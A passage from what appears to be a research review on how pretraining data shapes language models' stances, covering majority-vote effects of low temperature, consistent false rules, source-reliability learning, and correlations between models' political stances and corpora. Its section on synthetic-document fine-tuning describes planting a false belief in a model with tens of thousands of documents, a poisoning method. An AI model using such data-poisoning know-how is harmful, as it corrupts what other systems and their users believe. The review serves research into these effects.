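| The first kind | 0.90 / 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.994 / 0.002 / 0.004 | over 0.999 / under 0.001 / under 0.001 |
| The second kind | 0.30 / 0.46 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.59 / 0.16 | 0.102 / 0.865 / 0.033 |

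A model that can tell the sites apart has an average loss of 1.05 bits instead of 1.35. Training therefore rewards it for using any cue that distinguishes the camps, such as vocabulary, tone or the name of an outlet, and perhaps signs of reliability. When a user's question resembles posts on the second kind of site, the same cues lead the model to continue as those posts would. At temperature 0.2, rewording the question can then change the model's answer from almost always A to usually B.

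Most prompts give weaker evidence, and the ideal prediction is then an average of the two site-specific rows, weighted by how likely each kind of site is given the prompt. If the prompt makes the first kind of site 80% likely, the prediction is 0.78 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.10 for "disputed". B overtakes A only when the second kind is more than about 84% likely. At temperature 0, the answer switches from A to B at that point, even though the probabilities have barely changed.

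This may help explain why Röttger and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 switch sides when they replaced a question's opening with a near-synonym. It also fits Alali and colleagues' finding that models tended to support the country in a territorial dispute whose language the prompt was in, since a page's language is a strong clue to which account of the dispute it gives. Both studies tested finished chatbots, though, so post-training may have contributed. In a model that behaves like the ideal one, 0.60 is only an average over a particular mix of contexts, and no single number describes the model's stance.

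For the same reason, a word's frequency across a whole corpus is a poor predictor of a model's answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories. "Sahara" made up 99% of the answers in its category, and "oak" 95%. In only 14 categories, the models' most common answer was also the one that occurs most often in text. The most common answer averaged 63% of the answers in its category, but it would have averaged 12% if the models had picked among the same answers in proportion to their frequency in text.

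This result is consistent with the derivation. The census used a general word-frequency list, but training teaches a model to match a word's frequency in a given context. "Oak" may well follow a request to name a tree far more often than its overall frequency suggests. Post-training can also sharpen a model's preferences. Still, the census does show that one cannot infer a chatbot's stance from a simple count of who said what.

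### When sampling acts as a majority vote

Suppressing minority answers can make a model more accurate if those answers are wrong. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask when a model can outperform everyone whose work it imitates. In their theory, several writers answer the same questions, and the ideal model's probabilities are the average of the writers' probabilities. At temperature 1, its expected score is therefore the average of their scores, so it cannot beat the best of them. At a low temperature, it gives the answer with the most support among the writers. This amounts to a majority vote, which can beat every individual writer if the writers make different mistakes.

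Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, leaving out games by players above a certain rating. The training data included the moves and results but not the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. At temperature 1, they played no better than the players they were trained on.

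Most of the gain came from relatively few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and blunder at different moments, so pooling their choices removes many of the blunders.

A third model, trained on games between players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Its training games had less varied moves in common positions than the other two sets did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left fewer independent errors for the vote to cancel.

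In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with statements of fact. They invented a world of people and places, and simulated writers who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2 on 10 million passages by these writers. When each of 100 writers was right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' accuracy.

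A model can do this well with such poor sources because the correct answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. About 20 of the 100 writers give the correct answer, while the other 80 make many different errors. No single wrong answer is given by close to 20 writers unless many of them make the same mistake.

### When the vote misleads

People often share mistakes. If A in the worked example is a popular misconception, lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.987 and nearly eliminates the correct minority answer. The procedure is the same as in the chess experiment, but here the errors are not independent.

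Abreu and colleagues show one way round this problem. In another experiment, their writers specialised in different parts of the invented world and wrote more often about what they knew. Each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, yet with enough writers the model could become almost perfectly accurate. Accuracy rose as the writers kept more strictly to their own subjects. They also prove that, with two writers, the model can beat both at temperature 1 only if, on the whole, the one who writes more about a question is more likely to be right.

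Political argument may not meet this condition. Partisans on Reddit write far more about politics than neutral users do, and a strong opinion doesn't guarantee expertise. The condition is more plausible for technical subjects, where specialists write much of the text. The vote may therefore help in some disputes and not in others, even within the same model.

Asking the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer does not solve the problem either. All the answers are drawn from the same probabilities, so the most common one is usually the one that was already most likely. If answer A has a probability of 0.60 and the other two have 0.25 and 0.15, A will nearly always be the most common in a sample of 25.

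In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tried such polls with five models post-trained to follow instructions. They sampled 25 answers per question from each model and also pooled the answers of all five. On questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, no method of combining the answers was consistently more accurate than a single answer. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

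Pooling different models failed because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Overlapping training text probably explains part of this, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found agreement even when there was no right answer. They showed the models random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict, with correlations of up to 0.35. Agreement between chatbots is therefore weak evidence for a disputed claim, and it may not reflect what their training text said.

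Lowering a model's sampling temperature can't correct errors in disputes about values, which have no correct answer. If 60 writers want abortion to be legal and 25 do not, a low temperature only makes the model repeat the larger group's view more consistently.

### Random errors and consistent ones

The theory of majority voting predicts that errors will cancel only if they are scattered rather than shared. In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the related question of whether next-word prediction favours correct answers when right and wrong ones are equally common. The main corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. Krestnikov used it to train small models of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch.

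One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as an answer of 2x + 11. In another, the wrong solutions to problems of the same type all contained the same mistake. A model might learn, for example, to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5. That rule is false, but someone who knows it can predict the wrong answer to any new problem of that type.

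Krestnikov first measured preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the model gave the correct one a higher probability. With random errors, the largest model did so in 87.4% of pairs. But a model with no preference could also score highly on this test. It would give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divide the other 0.5 among all the possible errors. With five equally likely errors, each would get 0.1, so the correct answer would be more probable in every pair.

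The current version of the study therefore adds up the wrong answers before making the comparison:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P over all possible wrong answers).

Each problem had one right and one wrong solution in the training text, so a model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0%. On a second corpus, where each problem appeared with only one solution, right or wrong, it scored 59.4%. The preference for correct answers is real, but the scores are only about nine points above 50%, far less than the 37 points that comparing pairs had suggested.

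On the main corpus, the smaller models scored below 50%, and the smallest scored only 18.6%. This does not necessarily mean that they preferred errors, because they had not fully learned the mathematics. In a related check with error-free training text, where the ideal score is 100%, a model of the smallest size scored only 64.1%, while one of the largest size scored 99.7%.

When the errors followed one consistent rule, the preference disappeared. On the second corpus, the correct answer's share was 50.1% at 86 million parameters. In separate runs with newer models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, the largest gave correct answers a share of 49.3% against a consistent false rule and 56.6% against random errors. The one exception was a false rule of a different design, which left the correct answer with a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov does not know which property of the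 rule explains this result.

Generalisation plausibly explains the main result. Each correct solution helps a model predict other correct solutions because they all follow the same rules, whereas a random error doesn't help it predict the next one. A consistent false rule generalises just as well as the true one. The ideal model in the derivation would match the frequencies in both cases, so the nine-point preference comes from how real models differ from the ideal one.

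### The argument that Krestnikov withdrew

Krestnikov originally explained the results through compression. Predicting text well is equivalent to storing it in few bits, and text that follows simple rules takes fewer bits to store. On this account, the more complicated a set of false rules is, the more strongly a model should favour the truth. The evidence seemed to support this, since the correct answer won 46.6% of pairs against one false rule and 88.3% against ten.

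On the summed measure, the trend reversed, with the correct answer's share falling from 47.9% with one false rule to 38.7% with ten. Adding rules had split the probability of error among more wrong answers, so the correct answer more easily outscored each one without becoming more probable itself. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system and that it appears at every model size.

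How much probability a model gives the correct answer seems to depend on whether it can predict which error will appear. In a later experiment, each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was off by one of ten fixed amounts. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share of the probability was 43.4% when one visible digit in the problem determined the amount, and 54.9% against randomly chosen errors. The lower figure may mean only that the model was less sure of the correct answer, not that it preferred a wrong one. Compared only with the wrong answer that the digit determined, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability.

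### When one side is more common

Krestnikov also varied how much of the training text was wrong. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, frequency largely determined whether the smallest model favored the true rule or the false one.

| Share of problems that followed the false rule | Pairs in which the model preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
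| 80% | 90.4% |

Comparing pairs is sound here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer. The figures in the right-hand column are shares of pairs, not probabilities. An ideal model that always gave the false answer a probability of 0.6 would rank it higher in every pair, so the 72.2% reflects an imperfect model that leans towards the more common rule.

Correct answers received more probability when the errors were random. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. The rest was spread over many wrong answers, so, as with the majority vote, the correct answer could still be the most probable single choice even though 80% of the corpus was wrong.

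The difference also appeared when the models wrote out solutions to problems at temperature 0. After training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the largest model solved 52.8% of the problems when the training errors were random and 35.5% when they followed a rule. Krestnikov found a similar weakness on ordinary prose, using Wikipedia paragraphs in which a fixed scheme replaced names with other names. The models preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so training had not filtered out the consistent substitutions.

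### From arithmetic to ideologies

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and applying these results to public argument is an inference. Ideologies, national histories and conspiracy theories resemble the consistent false rule in that their parts fit together, so a reader who knows some of a writer's views can often guess the others. If they are similar enough to that rule, a model trained to predict the next word will learn each of them as a system, whether or not it is true, while scattered misconceptions would tend to cancel out. The probability the model gives each system would then depend mainly on how often people write in support of it and on which camp the prompt resembles.

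One reason to doubt the analogy is that a false account of history has to coexist with dates, documents and eyewitness reports in the corpus. Krestnikov tried something similar by adding steps to the problems to check the false rule's results in other ways. The smallest model then preferred the correct answer in 70.9% of pairs, and the largest in 60.5%. Krestnikov did not apply the summed measure to these runs, so they are only suggestive. Still, they make it plausible that models favor a false system less when the text also contains checks that expose it. That would help the scientific account of climate change more than either side of an argument about abortion.

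## Does a model give more weight to sources that look reliable?

A model that uses vocabulary and tone to tell rival camps apart, as in the worked example with two kinds of site, associates each claim with the camp that makes it. Some researchers suspect that a model also learns which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of its training data, and absorbs other claims from those texts more readily. It would then repeat those claims when answering questions that mention no source. If so, a position found in a few well-regarded publications could outweigh one that many more people argue for in comment threads.

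### A test with random tags

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with sources that had no prior reputation. The researchers further trained a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters on text about 4,000 famous people, after replacing most of their names with meaningless aliases. The text included definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is Cleopatra's alias and "qwerty" is a tag, a random string that stands in for a source.

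In the first phase, the model trained on definitions and on questions and answers about the aliases. For 1,000 people, the definitions carried one tag and always matched the answers. For example, a definition might say that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and an answer would say that "xyz" was a queen. For another 1,000, the definitions carried a different tag and never matched the answers. A definition might say that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers described someone who had lived in the United Kingdom. Definitions and answers were in separate documents, so the model could learn which tag was reliable only by connecting them.

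The second phase contained only new definitions, including 320 with each of these tags. The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases, such as what "xyz" did for a living. The model answered more questions correctly when the alias's definition had carried the reliable tag.

The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, so better memorising does not explain this. The difference was whether it later used a definition, by applying what it knew about the person to the alias. The tags were random, and the second phase gave no hint of which definitions were right, so the difference must have come from the first phase. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Ordinary next-word training had changed how the model learned from later text, although nobody had designed it to.

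The researchers describe the effect as small but significant, and it held over 20 runs. It was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, and only when the person's name came last in the definition. A much weaker version appeared in a small model they trained from scratch on number puzzles.

One result doesn't fit the hypothesis well. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this. In a version that merged the two phases, the model did better with the reliable tag, as expected. Perhaps the first phase mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag.

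The researchers also weakened the link between tags and accuracy. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference. When one tag was right for 95% of people and the other for 5%, the model absorbed false definitions with the more reliable tag more than true definitions with the less reliable one, even though the training answers contradicted those false definitions. A model can therefore absorb a source's errors because the source is usually right.

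### How a tag could change learning

Each training example pushes a model's parameters in some direction, called a gradient. If a definition pushes them in a similar direction to the answers that follow from it, learning the definition also improves those answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these directions after the first phase, before the model trained on any of the new definitions. Definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with their answers than definitions with the unreliable tag.

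Training in small batches may be the cause, since it is known to encourage such alignment. The effect shrank as the researchers made the batches larger and nearly vanished when one batch held almost all the data. However, the model's accuracy on everything else also fell, so this evidence is inconclusive.

The model might instead store all the definitions but learn to retrieve only those from the reliable tag. Using a probe, the researchers could not identify from the model's activations which tag had accompanied an alias, so the model probably does not check the source when it answers. If real models work the same way, a claim's source may affect how firmly they learn it, but they may be unable to tell a user what that source was.

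*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) says that the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain why the source's statements fit the other data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a similar description of the same behaviour, in which the tags come to mean something like "true" and "false". They regard it as an interpretation rather than an explanation, since training never rewarded the model for applying those meanings to new aliases.

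### Truthfulness as a trait of a type of writer

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose a related account in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Writers who are usually right may have other things in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these writers into a "persona", or type of writer, and infer from a prompt whether a writer of that type is likely to have written what comes next.

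Researchers trained Alpaca, an early assistant model, on true answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4%, even though the questions concern unrelated facts. Learning that blood type does not affect personality, for example, should not help with a question about climate. Training on false answers lowered the share to 9.8%. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not raise it, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the gain.

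Joshi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca may have learned to reject assumptions. On 83 questions adapted from another collection of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score from 54.2% to 59.4%, a gain within the margin of error. Training on false answers still clearly lowered the score, to 30.7%.

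A second experiment shows more directly how the training text matters. Joshi and colleagues invented four arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning, and trained a small model from scratch on equations by several fictional writers. Some writers' equations covered only three of the operators, and the researchers tested what the model would predict for those writers on the fourth.

In one version of the text, each writer seen on all four operators was either usually right about all of them or usually wrong about all of them. For a new writer seen on only three operators, the model gave true answers on the fourth if the writer had been right about those three, and false answers if the writer had been wrong. In the other version, each writer seen on all four was right about only two operators, with little overlap between writers. The model gave false answers on the fourth operator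 for the most accurate new writer, because the most similar writer seen on all four was wrong about that operator.

Probes of the model trained on consistent writers could recover both the true and the false answer from its activations before it gave either. The model seems to work out both answers, then choose one based on the type of writer. The persona account is about which learned answer the model gives, while implicit meta-learning is about how readily it absorbs a claim. Both depend on a source's reliability carrying over from one subject to another.

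### Newspapers over novels

Unlike tags, style is a feature of real text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether style affects which of two contradictory claims a model learns. For each of 1,000 invented people, they wrote five biographical passages in one style and five in another, with conflicting facts in the two styles, such as different birthplaces and employers. After training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both sets, they counted how often it gave the first style's fact a higher probability.

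| Styles compared | Pairs in which the first style's fact was more probable |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

Comparing pairs is fair here because each fact had only one rival, but it doesn't show how strong each preference was. The preference for newspapers over novels was about as strong when the researchers wrote the test sentences like a novel, so it did not come only from a match between training and test style. Preferences varied widely by model. A Pythia model of similar size favoured newspapers over social media in 77.3% of pairs, and among Pythia models the preference grew with size.

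Li and colleagues then asked where the preference comes from. They attributed biographies to made-up newspapers from two groups. For some of the people described, extra passages with no named source mostly supported the first group's claims. For the others, the two groups contradicted each other and there were no extra passages. The model came to favour the first group's claims about this second set of people, and the preference grew as a larger share of the extra passages about the first set supported that group. When the extra passages supported both groups equally, the model had no preference.

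With the same method, balanced support erased the preference for newspapers over novels, and text in which nine out of ten supporting passages agreed with the novels reversed it. Li and colleagues conclude that models favour features of text that tends to agree with most of the data. They did not repeat this during pretraining, so the original preference may have arisen differently. If it arose in the same way, "reliable" means only that a source usually agrees with other text. The majority view would then gain influence both because its claims are more common and because sources that usually agree with it get more weight, even on questions where nobody else has written anything.

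### From tags to realistic documents

Later work has deliberately used source labels in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that mixing useful text with junk reduced how much knowledge a model could store, and that a special marker on the useful text offset much of the loss. The marker worked like a web address, and the model learned without guidance which one accompanied useful text. However, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out, text counted as useful here because its subjects came up often, not because it agreed with other text. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can learn which sources are accurate.

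*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a similar benefit from attaching web addresses to ordinary web pages. Whole domain names worked about as well as full addresses, but endings alone, such as ".org", worked much worse. One proposed explanation is that the model learned to prioritise useful sites. The other is that the labels only helped it organise the text, without teaching it which sites were better.

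The most realistic test found little evidence that models give more weight to sources that look reliable. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on sets of 40,000 synthetic documents, each set supporting one false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known, credible people and institutions, to attribute it to fictional ones, or to remove all affiliations. The model accepted the claim about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered acceptance somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Clear support for the claim and consistency between documents mattered much more.

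This is evidence against a strong effect from prestigious names, but it is not conclusive. All the synthetic documents agreed with one another, so credible sources never conflicted with less credible ones as they did in the other experiments. The 40,000 documents supporting a claim may also have left little room for a more credible source to add to their effect. In a related test, Slocum and colleagues found that 10,000 documents were enough to make the model accept the more plausible claims in most answers.

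### Recognising the better source without relying on it

Chatbots also read sources when they search the web. Tests of this measure how finished assistants use documents in a prompt, rather than what the models absorbed in pretraining. They do show whether a model that can recognise a good source gives it more weight.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models pairs of contradictory claims about invented people, places and organisations, each from a different source. Eleven models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. All 13 leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. When the researchers added "can't be answered" as an option, most models still usually picked a side, although nothing in the prompt could settle the question. Repeating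 the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tested models on documents that imitated the styles of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to the anonymous forum 4chan, with matching web addresses. The models had instructions to disregard untrustworthy sources. In the first task, the only relevant document imitated an untrustworthy source, and the right response was to decline to answer. In the second, a trustworthy and an untrustworthy source gave different figures. The third task was to write a factual summary from one source of each kind, leaving out anything found only in the untrustworthy one. The table gives failure rates.

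| Model | Answered from 4chan alone | Failed to give the New York Times figure when Reddit differed | Failed to give the New York Times figure when 4chan differed | Used 4chan in a summary alongside the New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 45.8% | 24.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 33.8% | 13.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 12.7% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 29.8% |
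| o3 | 99.2% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 54.3% |

No model consistently relied on the better source. When the sources gave conflicting figures, the models mostly followed the better one, and those that reasoned before answering did so over 85% of the time when the weaker source was either forum. The models did much worse when they had to leave information out. When asked, they could all correctly say which sources were better, but they failed to act on that knowledge consistently. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

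Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that pretraining is part of the cause. Most models train on documents without any record of where they came from, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by style. Consistent with this, GPT-4o failed 28.8% of the time on 413 pairs of real news articles, where reliable and unreliable sources wrote in similar styles, compared with an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents.

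Models can also give too much weight to an outlet's name. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, the name of a respected or disreputable outlet could outweigh the evidence in the article. Telling the models to judge only the evidence reduced the name's influence by 89%.

### Swinging between truth and plausibility

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's grasp of truthfulness improves steadily as it reads more, as the persona account might suggest. They used copies of Olmo 3 and Apertus, another open model family, saved at different points in pretraining. They showed each copy obviously true or false statements, labelled as such, including the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. Then they tested it on 277 common misconceptions and 287 surprising truths, such as the fact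 that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model would get these wrong if it had learned from the labelled examples to judge whether a statement sounds true, and right if it had learned to judge whether the statement is true.

Both families swung between the two patterns from one copy to the next, even after trillions of tokens of training, while their results on standard benchmarks stayed stable. The sharpest swing that Wen and colleagues report comes from a related arithmetic test, in which a misleading pattern in the examples competed with the actual sum. The larger Olmo model went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 81.7% while training on about 40 billion tokens, a small part of its pretraining.

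Ordinary noise in training doesn't seem to explain these swings. A single further training step changed almost nothing, and averaging five copies of the model reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the model uses. Larger models used the general way more often.

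The experiment did not vary the source of a statement, so it does not test implicit meta-learning, but it makes the persona evidence harder to interpret. A direction in a model's activations that separates true from false statements at one point in training may separate plausible from implausible ones a little later. Sorting by truth and sorting by plausibility can give opposite results on disputed claims, where the popular answer often sounds right.

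### When both camps look authoritative

A reliable-looking style helps a model choose between two sources only if one of them lacks it. Li and colleagues found no preference between newspapers and scientific reports, so style is unlikely to determine which of two well-edited newspapers a model believes when they contradict each other. A state news agency can write in the same style as an independent one.

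A model may not be able to tell opposing sources apart by how often they agree with other text, either. Newspapers on opposite sides of a territorial dispute report the same football scores, earthquakes and election dates, so each can build up a good record on matters that nobody contests. If the results with random tags carry over to real text, a model would then give more weight to each paper's contested claims, including the false ones.

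Rival political camps also resemble the groups of writers in the arithmetic text, none of which was right about everything. Given a new writer, the model followed whichever known writer was most similar. In politics, a model that did the same would extend a camp's usual position to a new question, whether or not the camp is right about it. It could not rely on internal consistency to detect errors, since Krestnikov's models generally did not favour correct answers over a consistent false rule. Its stance would then depend mostly on how often each position appears in the training text and how the prompt is worded, as would that of a model that ignores sources.

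If models give more weight to text that looks reliable, this would affect their stances more when only one side has formal publications. On climate change, journals, textbooks and encyclopedias largely agree, so a model would favour the scientific account more than its share of the training text alone would predict. In a dispute about values, the same preference would favour whichever side has more professional writers, although good editing is not evidence that a moral position is right.

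Models may give a source's record of accuracy more weight for some kinds of claims than for others. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tested models with invented informants who had different records and explained the same event in either natural or spiritual terms. The records affected models' judgments of the spiritual explanations less than their judgments of the natural ones. The test put the records in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether pretraining leads models to make a similar distinction between facts and values.

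## Do a model's stances follow its training text or public opinion?

A model that learned its stances from how often people write each claim would follow whoever writes most, and most people may be on the other side. Suppose that a share p of the public holds a view, and that each of these people writes w times as much about it as each opponent does. Their share of the text is then

pw / (pw + 1 − p).

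If 30% of people hold a view and each writes four times as much as each of the others, they produce 63% of the text. If each writes 40 times as much, 2.4% of people can produce half of it. Pew Research Center found a gap of roughly that size between the most prolific political users of Twitter and everyone else.

Text and opinion can differ for other reasons too. A poll measures what adults in one country think now, while a corpus holds decades of writing from many countries. Some of that writing doesn't come from ordinary members of the public. Chinese state-linked content appears in AI training data, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. To find out whether a model resembles the text or the public, researchers have to measure all three on the same questions, including some on which the text and the public differ.

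### Eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every corpus they sampled. They also compared the positions in those corpora with the models' positions. A language model marked whether each document supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state. It marked a document as neutral if it only touched on a related topic or gave both sides equal weight. The researchers then gave the models 239 policy statements on the same eight issues and collected 2,160 answers to each.

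If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the balance of the text is

(S − O) / (S + O),

which runs from −1, when every document that takes a side is opposed, to +1, when every one is in favour. The same formula can turn a model's answers into a score. Because it leaves out neutral documents, it shows which side is ahead but not how many writers acknowledge the dispute.

The counts below are for the training data of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Ceron and colleagues describe the patterns for the two as very similar.

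| Policy | Documents for | Documents against | Balance in pretraining text | Balance in example answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | +0.60 | +0.94 |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | 4,219 | 1,137 | +0.58 | +0.94 |
| Larger welfare state | 1,427 | 438 | +0.53 | +0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | 859 | 534 | +0.23 | +0.71 |
| Law and order | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 | −0.39 |
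| Restrictions on migration | 413 | 588 | −0.17 | −0.67 |
| Free-market economics | 681 | 2,134 | −0.52 | −0.42 |
| Spending restraint | 363 | 1,289 | −0.56 | −0.53 |

The models mostly leaned the same way as their training text. They favoured the first four policies and opposed free-market economics, spending restraint and restrictions on migration. The signal on law and order was weak in the pretraining text and in every model except Pythia. Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model's scores and those of its training data averaged 0.88. For the Olmo 3 base model, it was 0.92 with the main pretraining corpus and 0.91 with the text from the final part of pretraining. It was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, but the correlation for Pythia was not statistically significant.

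### Why a high correlation proves less than it seems to

Eight issues are a small sample, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide. They run from 0.62 to 0.99 for the Olmo 3 base model and its main corpus, and from 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2. The intervals also treat the issues as independent, but people who want a larger welfare state often want more environmental regulation too, so the eight issues contain less information than eight unrelated ones would.

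Suppose a model supports the four left-wing policies in the table and opposes the four right-wing ones, all to the same degree. Its scores would reflect a general lean and nothing about how opinion varies from issue to issue, but they would still have a correlation of 0.93 with the pretraining column. A correlation of 0.92 could therefore mean that a model has learned the balance of argument on each issue, or only that both the model and the text lean left.

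Law and order is the best evidence for the more detailed match, since a model with a uniform lean would oppose law and order as firmly as spending restraint. But labelling errors may partly explain why its signal is weak, because errors that fall on both sides pull the balance towards zero. When the researchers compared two language models' labels with those of human annotators, precision (roughly how often a label is right) was lowest on law and order, at 69% for both models, compared with 85% and 79% on environmental protection.

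The corpora's stances also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, which makes it hard to show that a model follows its own corpus in particular. For example, the Olmo 3 base model has a correlation of 0.92 with its own corpus, Dolma 3, which in turn has a correlation of 0.95 with the Pile. Those two figures imply that the model's correlation with the Pile is at least 0.76, even though the Pile was used to train Pythia, not Olmo 3.

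The measurements are weakest for the base models, which often fail to follow instructions. Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. Pythia also gave many invalid answers, which may be why its correlation is lower. Correlation also ignores the size of the scores. If a model's scores were all one tenth of the corpus's, the correlation would be 1 even though the model would be nearly neutral.

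Ceron and colleagues say that their result is an association and does not show that changing the training data would change the model. Their study also doesn't measure public opinion. If most people also favour environmental protection, a model that follows its training text and one that follows public opinion would give the same answers.

### Supreme Court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, made the three-way comparison on 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. They took public opinion from an existing survey in which 1,500 to 2,158 Americans per case said whether they agreed with the Court's position.

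The researchers put the same questions to eight assistant models. Each question gave one view that some people hold and another that other people hold, and the model had to choose between them. They used six versions of the prompt and took five answers to each at temperature 1, so a model's score on a case is the share of 30 answers that agreed with the Court. As with the questionnaires, the forced choice meant that a model could not acknowledge the dispute.

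To measure the text's stance, Xu and colleagues searched five public corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, including the names of the parties. They kept documents of fewer than 4,000 words. In Dolma, an earlier version of the corpus behind Olmo 3, this left between 57 and 2,005 documents per case. Llama 3 70B rated each document's support for the Court's position from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). They then converted the average rating to a probability, which is equivalent to subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. In their example, an average of 4 becomes 0.75 in favour and 0.25 against.

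The public and the documents disagreed sharply on some cases.

| Case | Court's position | Public agreeing | Average rating of documents | Rating as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bostock v. Clayton County* | Employers may not fire people for being gay | 83.3% | 4.75 | 0.94 |
| *Parents Involved v. Seattle* | Limits schools' use of race in admissions | 84.8% | 2.73 | 0.43 |
| *Baze v. Rees* | Lethal injection is constitutional | 78.8% | 2.25 | 0.31 |
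| *Trump v. Vance* | State prosecutors may obtain a president's tax records | 61.3% | 1.51 | 0.13 |
| *Jones v. Mississippi* | Allows life sentences for some juvenile offenders | 29.4% | 4.01 | 0.75 |

On lethal injection, opponents made up about 21% of the public. If the probability of 0.31 were a share of the text, each opponent would have to write about eight times as much as each supporter. Researchers have found much larger gaps in participation on social media, but a difference in time or in who writes about court cases could produce the same result.

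The correlation between the public's agreement and the average document rating, calculated from Xu and colleagues' figures for 30 of the 32 cases, is close to zero. This makes the cases a better test than the eight policy issues, because a model cannot easily match both the text and the public.

The two Olmo models matched the text more closely. They are the only models in the study that trained on exactly one of the corpora, Dolma. The version trained on example answers had a correlation of 0.57 with Dolma, and the version trained further on preferences had a correlation of 0.63. Neither correlated significantly with the public as a whole, Democrats or Republicans. With 32 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the correlations with these groups must have been lower.

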